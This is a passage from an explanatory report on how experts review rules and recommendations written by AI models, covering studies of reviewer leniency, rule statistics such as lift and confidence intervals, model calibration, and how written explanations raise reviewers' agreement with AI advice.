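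The experts were more critical and more confident when the network was small. On the smallest network, 70% of their verdicts were negative and they rated their confidence at 4.0 out of 5. In the last scenario, which was more complex, 60% were positive and the confidence rating was 3.3. Di Filippo and colleagues suggest that reviewers struggle to analyse a rule in depth when they have more information to take in. That is plausible, but the experts judged different rules in the two scenarios, and the later rule may have been better.

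Reviewers also disagreed about the rule in the last scenario. One thought it "should work fine", and another approved of its direction and its event filter. A detection engineer with more than five years' experience did not believe its event tracking would work, and a fourth reviewer could not tell where the text it searched for had come from. The researchers used the experts' opinions as the final test of quality and did not run the rule against an attack, so they could not find out who was right.

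The study's design limited which mistakes the experts could find. The researchers had already removed rules with invented addresses or unrelated flaws, so the experts did not see the most obvious errors. The experts also judged the rules one at a time, so the study cannot show whether they would have noticed that two rules conflicted or that no rule covered one of the flaws.

### When reviewers accept nearly everything

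Specialists were far more lenient in the experiment by Srinivasan and Menzies, in which a model generated claims about how to set up software and manage projects. The nine specialists, who had between 2 and 30 years' experience, accepted 55 of the 61 claims, 8 of them after rewording, and rejected only one.

The rejected claim concerned the PostgreSQL database. Its fsync setting makes the database wait until new data has reached the disk, and a second setting protects against pages left half written by a crash. The model's claim was that anyone who turns fsync off should keep the second setting on to reduce the risk of damage. The specialist replied that this makes no sense if the goal is to reduce risk, since fsync is already off. The advice sounds prudent, and a reviewer has to know what both settings do to see the problem.

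Most of the claims were much vaguer than a Snort rule. They typically described a tendency, for example that more changes to a project's requirements are likely to raise its cost. Such claims are hard to call false, which may partly explain the difference in approval rates. A rule that holds an invoice or refuses a benefit cannot be this vague, because the software has to decide each case.

The experiment also shows how much the final rules can depend on who reviews them. Two specialists judged the same eight claims about which features a software team should build first. Each accepted six unchanged, but not the same six. One reworded the remaining two and kept all eight, while the other was unsure about two and kept six. An organisation that sends each draft to only one expert would have adopted one of these sets without learning of the disagreement.

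Srinivasan and Menzies then tested whether the reviewed rules were useful. A model used them to suggest four settings for a task, two it expected to work well and two it expected to work badly. A search program learned from both kinds and chose further settings, up to a total of 24. The results were in the best statistical group on 7 of 8 tasks. But EZR, a simple search program that uses no language model or expert, also reached the best group on 7, and a model without any rules did so on 6. If we compare only the typical result on each task, the reviewed rules did better than EZR on 7 tasks and equally well on the other.

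This doesn't show how much the review contributed, because the experiment didn't also test the model with the claims as they were before the specialists corrected them. The test may also be unable to reveal a wrong rule. The two different rule sets led to the same typical result, which Srinivasan and Menzies attribute to the subsequent search steering both towards the same setting. A benefits office has no such later stage, so if the rule is wrong, the family does not get the food aid.

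Reviewers accepted a similar share of classification rules in *From Confusion to Clarity* (Gupta, Giri and Talur, 2026). A model sorted products from the Indian online shop Flipkart into 351 categories. Where it often confused two categories, such as women's Western wear and women's ethnic wear, it wrote a rule for telling them apart. The three researchers each independently judged 50 of these rules, rejecting any that were incorrect, misleading, incomplete or unhelpful. They accepted the rule in 131 of 150 verdicts (87.3%).

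Gupta, Giri and Talur, who invented the method, did this check themselves rather than giving it to the staff who maintain the shop's catalogue. They recommend that domain experts approve the rules where mistakes would have serious consequences. In their own check, the three saw a few products from both categories beside each rule, including some of the misclassified products from which the model had derived it. A rule that fit those products but failed on others could therefore look sound.

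The 12.7% rejection rate matters because the model consults many rules at once. It received about 28 for an average Flipkart product, and if the sample is representative, the researchers would have rejected three or four of those. The full method still sorted products more accurately than the alternatives that also left the model unchanged. A set of rules can therefore improve results overall even when a fair number of them are faulty, and Gupta, Giri and Talur say that the improvement does not establish that any individual rule is correct.

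The approval rate also doesn't account for rules that the model never wrote. The method produces rules only for confusions that have already occurred, and only for the most frequent of these, which account for about three quarters of the errors on the training data. A reviewer could carefully check all 455 Flipkart rules and still not learn which confusions have no rule.

### Rules that contradict what experts know

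The database specialist and the network experts caught mistakes that clashed with something they knew. Two older cases from medicine show that experts' knowledge can expose a mistake even in a rule that the data supports. In both, a machine-learning program derived the rules from patients' records, and no language model was involved.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One program learned readable rules, including one that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to send them home would have denied them the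 treatment that lowered their risk.

Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so the rule immediately looked wrong to them. More data from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, because the rule correctly described what had happened there. The doctors could catch it because their knowledge came from outside those records. The researchers had also trained a neural network, which predicted deaths more accurately but did not produce readable rules. It had presumably learned the same pattern, and perhaps others like it that nobody would find, so the researchers decided not to use it on patients.

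In *Expert-augmented machine learning* (2020), Gennatas and colleagues used disagreements between clinicians and patient records to look for problems in rules. A program derived 126 rules from intensive care records, each describing a group of patients. Fifteen clinicians estimated how each group's risk of death compared with that of all patients, and the researchers checked these estimates against the records. By examining the rules with the largest disagreements, they found one miscoded variable and one hidden confounder, a factor outside the rule that had distorted the pattern. Predictions for new patients improved when the researchers removed the rules with the most disagreement.

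A rule that contradicts an expert may still be right, because experts hold mistaken beliefs too. Gennatas and colleagues found that clinicians agreed with the data on most rules but overestimated or underestimated the risk in some groups. A reviewer who rejects every surprising rule would also reject the ones an organisation could learn the most from. It is more useful to ask why the rule and the expert disagree. In the pneumonia case, the doctors could explain the disagreement once they thought of intensive care.

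Experts never ask that question about a wrong rule that matches their expectations. Suppose that hospitals seldom gave intensive care to pneumonia patients over 85, and that more of them died partly because of this. A rule that rates these patients as high-risk would then exaggerate the effect of age, just as the asthma rule hid the effect of asthma, because treatment distorted the pattern in both cases. But a doctor would approve the rule without questioning it, because everyone expects very old patients to die more often. The procedure of Gennatas and colleagues would also miss the error, because the clinicians' estimates would agree with the records.

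This weakness probably matters more for language models than for programs that learn from records. A rule mining program can produce a rule as odd as the asthma one because it doesn't learn from what doctors believe. A language model has learned from textbooks, guidelines and discussions among experts, so even its mistakes are likely to resemble what an expert would say. None of the studies compared the two directly, but this resemblance would explain why reviewers easily objected to a wrong port, which is a matter of fact, while an invoice limit of 5,000 instead of 8,000 could pass unnoticed.

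### Verdicts without right answers

All of the studies in which people reviewed model-written rules recorded verdicts, but none planted errors, so we can't calculate a catch rate from their results. In the intrusion-detection study, about 25 of 40 verdicts were negative. The experts' catch rate was 100% if they rejected every wrong rule, but about 62.5% if all the rules were wrong. It would also average about 62.5% if they had rejected rules at random, whatever the share of wrong ones.

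The results from the software specialists are just as ambiguous. They rejected, reworded or doubted 14 claims and accepted 47 unchanged. If those 14 were the only faulty claims, the specialists caught them all, but if another 14 were among the 47 they accepted, they caught half. Dong and colleagues found that experts who reviewed a model's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of planted false scores, but a teaching score, unlike a rule, can't be wrong because it leaves out an exception.

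A single catch rate would hide differences between kinds of mistake. Reviewers' comments suggest that experts are good at finding wrong ports and conditions that match too much. The comments provide almost no information about whether experts catch lost exceptions, conflicts between rules or rules that the model never proposed, because the reviewers mostly saw one finished rule or claim at a time. If a reviewer caught nine out of ten wrong ports but only one out of ten lost exceptions, none of these studies would have detected the difference.

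## Do statistics from past cases help a reviewer judge a rule?

The reviewers described so far judged rules mainly by their wording, their source and what they knew about the field. Many organisations have an archive of past cases, and a program can test a draft rule on them in seconds. The results can expose mistakes that are hard to see in the text, such as a limit so low that the rule holds nearly every invoice. They can also make a worthless rule look excellent, especially to a reviewer who looks only at the percentage.

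### Five figures for one rule

Suppose clerks found that 600 of the 20,000 invoices in the archive were false or faulty. The invoice rule matches 60 of these and misses the other 540. It also matches 340 sound invoices.

| Figure | Formula | Invoice rule |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | number of matching cases | 60 + 340 = 400 |
| Support | number of matching cases for which the conclusion was true | 60 |
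| Rule confidence | support ÷ coverage | 60 ÷ 400 = 15% |
| Base rate | all cases for which the conclusion was true ÷ all cases | 600 ÷ 20,000 = 3% |
| Lift | rule confidence ÷ base rate | 15% ÷ 3% = 5 |

The *base rate* is the share of bad invoices in the whole archive. *Lift* compares the share of bad invoices among those matching a rule with the base rate, so a lift of 5 means that an invoice matching the rule was five times as likely to be bad as one picked at random. Rule confidence means little without this comparison. For example, a rule to pay every invoice received on a Tuesday would be right about 97% of the time, because 97% of all invoices are sound. Its lift would be about 1, so the rule would be no better than paying every invoice.

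Lift can mislead too. If a rule matched a single invoice in the archive and that invoice happened to be bad, its lift would be 33, the highest possible with this base rate.

The rule finds 60 of the 600 bad invoices, or 10%. None of the five figures is this share, which people often confuse with rule confidence. Kliegr and colleagues cite an experiment in which about half the participants, when estimating a conditional probability, mostly gave the reverse one.

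### Nine out of ten or eighty out of a hundred

Suppose a model proposes two more rules for holding invoices. The first was right in 9 of its 10 matching cases and the second in 80 of 100. The first rule's 90% is less reliable than the second's 80% because it is based on only ten cases. A rule that is really right only 60% of the time would score at least 9 out of 10 about once in 22 tries, but at least 80 out of 100 less than once in 10,000.

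A confidence interval turns this difference into a range. The Wilson interval, which suits small counts, uses the number of cases the rule got right (k), the number of matching cases (n) and, for 95% confidence, z = 1.96:

(k + z²/2) ÷ (n + z²) ± z ÷ (n + z²) × √(k(n − k)/n + z²/4)

The part before the ± is the middle of the interval. It is roughly the percentage of right cases after adding two right and two wrong ones to the count, which changes a short record a lot and a long one hardly at all. The interval is about 60% to 98% for the first rule and 71% to 87% for the second. Both are centered on 79%, so the counts don't show which rule is better. But if a rule must be right at least 70% of the time to be worth using, only the second has good evidence that it meets that standard.

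For the original invoice rule, 60 out of 400 gives an interval of 12% to 19%, well above the base rate of 3%. This assumes that the invoices are independent. If one gang sent 50 of the 60 bad ones, the archive contains far fewer than 60 separate frauds, and the true uncertainty is much greater.

### Lucky rules

The interval also assumes that nobody chose the rule because of its score. This assumption is hard to satisfy with language models, which can easily write hundreds of drafts to choose from. A worthless rule that is right half the time, like a coin toss, has about a 1% chance of scoring at least 9 out of 10. Ten tosses have 1,024 equally likely sequences, of which one has ten heads and ten have exactly nine, so the probability is 11/1,024.

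Among 1,000 such rules, about 11 will do this well. If a program forwards only the best scorers, the reviewer receives 11 rules that look excellent and never sees the other 989. Longer records protect against this, because the chance that a coin toss is right in at least 80 of 100 cases is less than one in a billion.

Selection matters with fewer drafts too. Amazon's system writes several draft rules for each software flaw and requires a rule to classify at least eight of ten invented requests correctly. A rule that guessed by coin flip would pass this test 5.5% of the time, and at least one of 25 such rules would pass about 75% of the time. Amazon's drafts are presumably much better than random guessing and have to pass other checks, but a pass is still weaker evidence if it came after many attempts.

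The remedy is to set aside part of the archive before anyone drafts or selects rules, then test the selected rules on these *held-out cases*. On ten new cases each, the 11 lucky rules would average about five correct answers, and the chance that at least one of them scored 9 or more again would be about 11%. But if the team keeps changing a rule until it does well on the held-out cases, the team is selecting for luck again and needs new cases.

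If a model drafts a rule from a policy document without seeing the archive of past cases, reviewers can test the rule on the whole archive. They lose this advantage once someone uses the archive to choose between drafts.

Held-out testing works least well for rules that match few cases. *RCProb* (2026), which describes a way to extract rules from groups of decision trees, compares the probability it assigns to each rule's conclusion with how often the rule is right on held-out records, but it has to exclude rules that match none of those records. If an accounts department sets aside a fifth of its archive, a rule that matches 10 cases in the archive will match only about two of the held-out cases, too few to confirm or refute it.

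### How people read the figures

Psychologists have long known that people pay too little attention to sample size. In a classic problem, a large and a small hospital both record the days on which more than 60% of newborns are boys, and participants say which hospital will record more such days. The small one will, because its daily percentage varies more, but only 22% of participants chose it. Kliegr and colleagues point out that even psychologists who know statistics make this kind of mistake, and they predict that people who read rules will likewise give too much weight to a rule's confidence and too little to its support.

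Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim tested this prediction in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2019). They used programs to derive rules about films, mushrooms, road deaths and quality of life in cities. Crowd workers in the United States, Britain and Canada then saw two rules at a time and indicated on a five-point scale which was more plausible. Over five experiments, 390 people gave nearly 3,000 judgements. The researchers chose topics on which participants could understand a rule but not reliably tell whether it was true.

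One experiment used 32 pairs of rules about film ratings. Forty people saw only the rules, and another 40 also saw how many films matched each rule and how many of those it had rated correctly, as counts and as a percentage. In one pair, the rule that English-language films are bad was right for 518 of 995 films (52%). The same rule limited to films from 2010 was right for 29 of 55 (53%). The 95% intervals are 49% to 55% and 40% to 65%, so the extra percentage point is no reason to prefer the second rule.

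People preferred rules with higher rule confidence when they could see the figures (a correlation of 0.24, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one), but not when the figures were hidden (0.00). Support made no detectable difference when people could see it (−0.08). With only 160 judgements in each group, the experiment could have missed a small effect. It also didn't test whether ignoring support led people to choose worse rules.

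A reviewer can reasonably prefer rules with high confidence. In *Interactive Machine Teaching by Labeling Rules and Instances* (2024), a program learned from texts that sets of rules had labelled. On every dataset, its accuracy depended more on the rules' precision than on how many texts they covered. But reviewers go wrong when they trust a percentage from 10 cases as much as one from 1,000.

Kliegr and colleagues expect this mistake to be worst for rules with high rule confidence and low support, because people are most overconfident when evidence looks strong but comes from few cases. Programs that learn rules from data also tend to select rules that fit a few cases very well. A reviewer may therefore fail to correct the program's error, though nobody has tested this with experts.

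### Why a longer rule can look better

Adding a condition to a rule with "and" can never make it match more cases, but people often judge as if it could. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, participants read about Linda, a woman who had studied philosophy and cared about social justice. About 85% thought she was more likely to be a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

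The comparison with rules is imperfect because a further condition may improve a rule's record. For example, large invoices from new suppliers can be bad more often than all invoices from new suppliers. Fürnkranz and colleagues therefore mostly paired long and short rules with similar coverage and rule confidence, and hid the figures. If people had judged only by how well the rules worked, length should have made little difference.

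In 1,002 judgements of 158 pairs of rules, people preferred longer rules about mushrooms (a correlation of 0.37) and cities (0.20). Length had no clear effect for rules about road deaths or films. In one mushroom pair, the first rule used only smell and the second used the gills, stalk, ring and spores. The second reads more like a description by someone who knows mushrooms.

Part of the preference may come from misreading "and". If someone invites "friends and colleagues" to a party, the guests needn't be both. A reader who takes "and" this way will think each condition adds cases. In a second experiment, the researchers added test questions that people could answer only if they noticed that two conditions in a rule were incompatible. Among those who passed, the preference for longer rules vanished for cities (−0.03) and fell to 0.28 for mushrooms. But the new questions also raised the share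 of people who failed the entry quiz from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms, so the remaining participants may just have been more careful.

In a further experiment, other workers rated how relevant each condition seemed. For rules about cities, the rating of the most relevant condition predicted people's preferences slightly better than the average rating did (0.31 against 0.29). Similarly, a reviewer might accept the invoice rule because new suppliers sound risky, and hardly think about the 5,000.

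None of the participants in these experiments took part as experts, but Fürnkranz and colleagues cite a 1993 study in which medical experts rejected rules from a decision tree as too short and preferred explanations that weighed every attribute. This suggests that expertise doesn't remove the preference for detail, although doctors may have good reason to want more than one or two signs before accepting a diagnosis.

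### Counts or percentages?

Kliegr and colleagues recommend writing "80 out of 100" instead of "80%", because people make fewer mistakes in probability problems when they see counts. They also advise against giving a rule's support as a percentage of all past cases. People tend to trust a 10% sample more than a 1% sample, but 10% of 100 invoices is only 10, while 1% of 20,000 is 200.

These recommendations come from general psychology, and the film experiment is a reason for caution because its participants saw counts and still ignored support. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (Cao, Liu and Huang, 2024) later compared percentages and counts directly, though for single predictions rather than rules. Fifty people without training in skin cancer diagnosis judged 15 images of skin marks, first alone and then with a model's suggestion, which was correct for 12 of the images. One group saw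 no figure for the model's certainty, two saw a percentage and one saw counts. The group given counts read, for example, that of 100 similar marks, the model would call 72 benign and be correct on 51 of those.

Only the people who saw counts switched to the model's answer more often when the model was more certain. However, they were no better at rejecting bad advice. When the model was wrong and disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 12 out of 21 times (57%), compared with 8 out of 18 (44%) for those who saw no figure. That difference could be chance, and each group had only about a dozen people. The researchers calculated the counts from the model's estimated probability, not from real cases. The display also gave two numbers where the others gave one, so the format may not have been the only reason for the result.

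A figure can also persuade people whatever its value. Cao and colleagues cite a study in which people relied on a model more when they were given any figure for its accuracy, even 50% on a choice between two options.

People can give useful verdicts on rules that a program proposes. In *Interactive Weak Supervision* (Boecking, Neiswanger and colleagues, 2020), users judged rough labelling rules one at a time, and models trained with their feedback did about as well as models trained with feedback from simulated users who knew the right answers. But these models combine many rules, so they can work well despite a few bad ones. No published experiment appears to have compared experts' reviews of model-written rules with and without figures from past cases, so the effect of those figures on the share of errors they catch is unknown.

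### What the archive cannot reveal

An archive records an invoice as bad only if somebody noticed the problem. Suppose clerks checked every large invoice from a new supplier but only a random fifth of the rest. The 540 bad invoices they found outside the rule would then imply about 2,700 in total there, and the true base rate would be 13.8% instead of 3%. The rule's lift would fall from 5 to about 1.1, because most of its apparent success came from clerks checking the invoices it covers more often. Testing the rule on held-out invoices would not correct this if the clerks had checked those in the same uneven way.

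Some fields also contain information that nobody had when the case arrived. A draft rule might hold any invoice with the status "disputed". Nearly all such invoices in the archive are bad, because clerks set the status after they find a problem. New invoices don't have that status yet, so the rule would get nearly perfect figures on the archive but hold no new invoices. To avoid this, the test has to use each record as it was on the day the invoice came in.

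Conditions can also change. If prices rise by a fifth, more ordinary invoices will exceed 5,000, and the rule will hold more sound invoices. Testing the rule on a random split of the archive would not reveal this, because both parts cover the same years. Setting aside the most recent months for testing would reveal a change that has already begun, but not a later one.

Confounding, as in the rule about asthma and pneumonia, also survives a held-out test, because the held-out cases contain the same distorted pattern.

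### When rules overlap

Figures for one rule don't show what it adds to the rules already in force. Suppose a second rule holds large invoices from suppliers with free email addresses. It matches 300 invoices, of which 50 are bad, so its rule confidence is 17%, slightly better than the first rule's 15%. But the first rule already holds 200 of the 300, including 45 of the bad ones. Adding the second rule would hold 100 more invoices, of which only 5, or 5%, are bad.

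With many rules, a program can estimate their contributions together. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RLIE*, do this for rules that a language model writes in plain English, for instance to detect fake reviews. The model sees 20 examples and proposes five rules. It then applies each rule to every training text and records +1 if the rule points to a fake, −1 if it points to a genuine review and 0 if it doesn't apply. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, combines these values (z) into a probability:

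log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

Here p is the probability that the review is fake, b is a constant and each w is the weight of one rule. The method fits all the weights at once, so two rules that match the same texts split the weight between them. A penalty pushes the weights of rules that add little towards zero. The model then receives the 20 texts with the largest errors and revises the rules or writes new ones, and the process repeats. The method uses a separate validation set to decide when to stop and which rules to keep, up to a limit of ten, and a third set for the final test.

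In an early version that used GPT-4o mini, a small model now long out of date, the weighted rules classified 71% of the reviews correctly. When the language model received the same rules and made the decision itself, it got 65% right, and giving it the weights as well didn't help. However, a method that refined a single rule was more accurate than the weighted rules on two of the six tasks.

A sound rule may have a low weight because it duplicates another rule, and it becomes important if someone deletes the duplicate. Yang and colleagues also discard any rule that applies to less than 20% of the training texts. The invoice rule applies to 2% of invoices, so it would fail this test, as would most rules for rare frauds.

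### A display for the invoice rule

A reviewer of the invoice rule could see these figures beside the text of the rule and its source:

| Item | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|
| Past result | Of 400 matching invoices, 60 were bad and 340 were sound |
| Likely range | Between 12 and 19 bad invoices per 100 held |
| Comparison | 150 bad per 1,000 among matching invoices, 30 per 1,000 among all invoices |
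| Held-out result | In the following six months, 11 of 90 matching invoices were bad (likely range 7 to 21 per 100) |
| Missed | 540 of the 600 bad invoices in the archive did not match |
| Overlap | The number of matching invoices that other rules already hold, and how many of those were bad |
| Sound invoice held | The first bill from the new electricity company |
| Bad invoice missed | An old supplier's invoice with changed bank details |

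The counts have the most experimental support, from general psychology and from the skin cancer experiment, but nobody has tested them with expert reviewers of rules. Kliegr and colleagues suggest the interval to make people notice a small sample, which is also untested. The base rate should be prominent because people tend to neglect it even when they have it. In one of Kahneman and Tversky's experiments, participants knew how many engineers and lawyers were in a group but guessed a member's profession mostly from a personal description. Putting both rates on the same line in the same units might help, but this is a guess. The case for held-out results is statistical and doesn't depend on how people read them.

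The evidence that seeing a rule's failures helps a reviewer is indirect. Kliegr and colleagues describe an experiment in which telling people to consider evidence on both sides reduced the share who argued one-sidedly from 50% to 27.5%. Examples of failure give a reviewer evidence against the rule without such an instruction. A program should pick them at random from the 340 sound invoices the rule held and the 540 bad ones it missed, and show several of each, since a single example may be untypical. If one of them is the electricity company's first bill, the reviewer may realise that the rule lacks an exception.

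## Do the model's own confidence and explanations help the reviewer?

The figures in that display come from counts of past invoices. A model can also state its confidence, such as "90% sure", and give a written reason for the rule. Both are easy to add to a review form, and Amazon's system already has a model score each draft rule for likely faults.

The model's stated confidence can help the reviewer only if it is usually lower for wrong rules than for right ones and the reviewer uses it well.

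### Calibrated but useless

Suppose again that 20 of 100 draft rules are wrong. The table shows four ways a model might score them.

| Score | Stated confidence | Average | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 80% for every rule | 80% | 0 points | 0.5 |
| Rough | 90% for 50 rules, of which 45 are right, and 70% for 50 rules, of which 35 are right | 80% | 0 points | 0.66 |
| Inflated | 99% for the 80 right rules, 97% for the 20 wrong ones | 98.6% | 20.2 points | 1 |
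| Reversed | 75% for the 80 right rules, 100% for the 20 wrong ones | 80% | 40 points | 0 |

*Calibration error* measures how far stated confidence is from the share of rules that are correct. The calculation groups rules with similar stated confidence, finds the gap in each group between average stated confidence and the share of correct rules, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. For the inflated score, that is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 97 = 20.2 percentage points.

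*AUROC*, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", measures how well a score separates right rules from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right rule scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The example has 80 × 20 = 1,600 such pairs. Under the rough score, the right rule scores higher in 675 pairs and ties in 750, so the AUROC is (675 + 375) ÷ 1,600, or 0.66, compared with an expected 0.5 for random scores.

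The flat score is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help the reviewer choose which rules to check. The reversed score is worse because it leads the reviewer to check the correct rules first. Its average still equals the share of rules that are correct, so a supplier could truthfully advertise that the model is 80% sure on average and right 80% of the time.

The rough score helps somewhat, but a reviewer who reads only the 50 rules with the lower score can find at most 15 of the 20 wrong ones.

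Calibration matters once an organisation sets a cut-off. For example, a reviewer who wants to accept only rules with at most a 5% chance of being wrong would reject those with a stated confidence below 95%. With the inflated score, all 20 wrong rules would pass this cut-off, even though the score separates them perfectly from the right ones.

### A yes or no instead of a percentage

Reviewers can fail to benefit from even a good score. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, studied this with 149 American loan specialists, who had 12 years' experience on average. Each decided on 50 real past loan applications, ten under each of five conditions, and earned ten cents for every correct decision. A model trained on the records of 300,000 applicants had estimated each applicant's chance of repaying on time, with an AUROC of 0.79.

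| What the specialists saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68% |
| The full score, from 0 to 100 | 70% |
| Whether the score was above 30 | 69% |
| Whether the score was above 50 | 74% |
| Whether the score was above 70 | 67% |

The specialists did best with a yes-or-no signal with a cutoff at 50, which gave them less information than the full score. They did 4 percentage points better than with the full score (95% interval roughly 1 to 7) and decided about 7% faster. Approving every application would have been right 66% of the time, and always following the yes-or-no signal would have been right 82% of the time.

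Removing information can help, odd as that seems. Suppose a specialist reads an application and puts the chance of repayment at 35%, while the model's score is 60. The model had every detail the specialist saw and more, and in this experiment the specialists' impressions added nothing to its score, so the right decision is to approve. But if the specialist averages the two figures, the result is 47.5%, and the specialist refuses the loan.

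When the message is "above 50" instead of 60, the specialist no longer knows that the case was close, because the message also covers scores in the 80s and 90s. If scores above 50 average 80, the specialist arrives at 57.5% and approves.

The vaguer message can also cause errors. Suppose a specialist's own estimate is 15% and the applicant's score is 95. With the full score, the average is 55% and the specialist correctly approves, but with only "above 50" it is 47.5% and the specialist refuses. The yes-or-no message therefore helps overall only if it corrects more decisions than it spoils. It did in the experiment, because the specialists gave their own impressions far too much weight.

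With the cut-off at 70, a "no" includes applicants with scores from 51 to 69, most of whom would repay, so specialists who follow it refuse good loans. Dreyfuss and Hoong had predicted that a cut-off of 50 would work best because refusing a good loan and approving a bad one cost the specialists the same.

A reviewer of rules is in a different position, mainly because the reviewer often knows something the model doesn't. For example, an accounts expert may know that the firm has just changed its electricity company. A signal that makes it harder for the expert to act on private doubts would then suppress the objections that the review is meant to bring out. The loan score was also based on recorded repayments, whereas a language model's stated confidence may not be based on any record of outcomes.

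The result may not hold even for other single decisions. Dreyfuss and Hoong cite a fact-checking study in which simplified signals did not beat the full score. People also may not want simplified signals. At the end of the loan experiment, 69 specialists chose the full score for themselves, 45 chose the yes or no, and 35 chose no AI.

### Two cues in one trial

In 2026 Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial of a cue that combined a general warning (the model's baseline accuracy) with colour-coded signals for each case. The trial involved 72 physicians and six written patient cases, three of which had planted errors.

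These two parts should affect physicians differently. The baseline accuracy is the same for all six cases, so by itself it can shift a physician's threshold by making them more or less suspicious of every case. Only a signal that varies between cases can raise sensitivity, because it can help the physician identify the faulty ones.

The cue combines baseline accuracy with colours, so comparing physicians who see both with physicians who see neither cannot show which part made a difference. The three sound cases give some indication, because physicians who had become more suspicious in general would also reject more good advice. Separating the two effects properly would require four groups: no cue, baseline accuracy only, colours only, and both. With 72 physicians, each group would have 18 people and 54 judgements of faulty cases, which is a small sample for detecting anything but a large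 effect.

The result of any such trial also depends on how well the colours match the errors. If every faulty case got a warning colour and no sound one did, the trial would test whether physicians heed a perfect signal. A real model would sometimes give a wrong answer a reassuring colour, and physicians who trusted the colours would then be more likely to miss the error.

### Explanations that win agreement

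*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested written explanations in a larger study. In it, 228 people made 3,002 screening decisions on 48 real submissions to the 2024 health equity contest run by MIT Solve, a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that supports social ventures. Seventy-two of the screeners were staff, judges or others connected with the programme, and the rest were students and recent graduates.

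GPT-4 recommended passing or failing each submission. Each screener worked under two of three conditions: no AI, a bare recommendation, or a recommendation with a written explanation. The table shows how often screeners agreed with GPT-4. In the first column, they had not seen its recommendation.

| GPT-4's recommendation | No AI | Bare recommendation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All submissions | 54% | 73% | 75% |
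| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Fail on a factual criterion | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Fail on a matter of judgement | 24% | 44% | 56% |

The factual criteria included whether a prototype existed and whether the project used technology. The criteria that required judgement were whether the application was complete and intelligible, and whether it was good enough to send to an outside reviewer. Explanations made a clear difference only for the judgement criteria, raising agreement by about 12 points. That figure comes from 17 submissions, though dozens of people judged each one. The experts were as susceptible as the students.

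More agreement with GPT-4 does not necessarily mean better screening, partly because of how the model produced its recommendations. For each criterion, it wrote its reasoning, then a short explanation, then a percentage chance of passing. It generated all of this as one continuous text, so the explanation influenced the percentage, and a second run could give a different percentage. Lane and colleagues say these percentages are not true probabilities. They set the pass mark at 75% so that more than half of the submissions would fail, as the organisers wished, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary. With a lower pass mark, GPT-4 would have recommended fewer rejections, and the unaided screeners, who passed 68% of what they saw, might have agreed with it more often.

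The researchers measured quality using separate ratings by MIT Solve judges. Without AI, the submissions that screeners passed scored 0.15 points higher for innovativeness than the ones they failed. The gap was 0.37 points with a bare recommendation and 0.31 when an explanation was added. In the same order, the gaps were 0.21, 0.36 and 0.29 for likely impact, and 0.26, 0.42 and 0.44 for feasibility. The recommendation itself therefore seems to have helped screeners pick better submissions. The explanation brought no further gain, and the differences between the two AI conditions are too small to establish that it did harm. A later version of the paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), also reports that explanations increased compliance but did not improve quality over bare recommendations.

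### When the model is wrong

When a reviewer is the last check, the cases that matter most are the ones the model gets wrong. A 2026 revision of the MIT Solve paper compares the screeners' decisions with those of an independent expert panel. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) quotes the revision's finding that explanations substantially increased wrong rejections, in which screeners turned down ideas the panel would have advanced. The explanations also suppressed "productive overrides", in which a person goes against bad advice.

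In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues had 257 medical students make 3,855 diagnostic decisions with advice from an AI system. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when the advice was wrong.

Whether explanations help overall depends on how much worse it is to approve a wrong rule than to reject a sound one. If the same effects held for 100 model-written rules, 20 of them wrong, reviewers with explanations would approve about 3.4 more of the 80 sound rules and about 0.9 more of the 20 wrong ones, for a net gain of 2.5 correct decisions. But the explanations would do more harm than good if approving a wrong rule were more than about four times as bad as rejecting a sound one. These effects are also what one would expect if explanations mainly shifted reviewers' threshold for approval and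 did little to improve their ability to tell sound rules from wrong ones.

The effect may be weaker for people who can judge the case themselves. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026) describes a study of skin diagnosis in which non-experts deferred to the AI even when it was wrong, while clinicians were more likely to catch its errors. The MIT Solve experts had no such advantage. One possible reason is that a clinician can check a diagnosis against what is visible on the skin, whereas nothing in an application settles whether it deserves a reviewer's time.

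Explanations also draw attention away from the evidence. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tracked where people looked while they decided whether to accept an AI system's advice on a shift plan. When given explanations, they looked more at the explanation and less at the plan they had to judge. They liked having the explanations, but these did not significantly change how much advice they accepted or how sure they felt.

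In the MIT Solve experiment, screeners had a countdown of two and a half minutes for each submission. GPT-4's explanations were about 200 words per criterion, so reading them for all five criteria would have taken about four minutes at an ordinary pace. Decision times were about the same in all three conditions, so any time screeners spent reading the explanations must have reduced the time they spent on the application.

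A reason can also be wrong when the verdict is right. MIT Solve later used an AI screening tool in its regular contests and audited 80 of the submissions it had passed or failed. According to MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?*, people agreed with the tool's decision on 70 of them. But when people and the tool both failed a submission, people judged at least one of the tool's listed reasons incorrect 53% of the time. Reviewers would therefore often be wrong about such submissions if they judged the verdict by its reasons or assumed the reasons were right because the verdict was.

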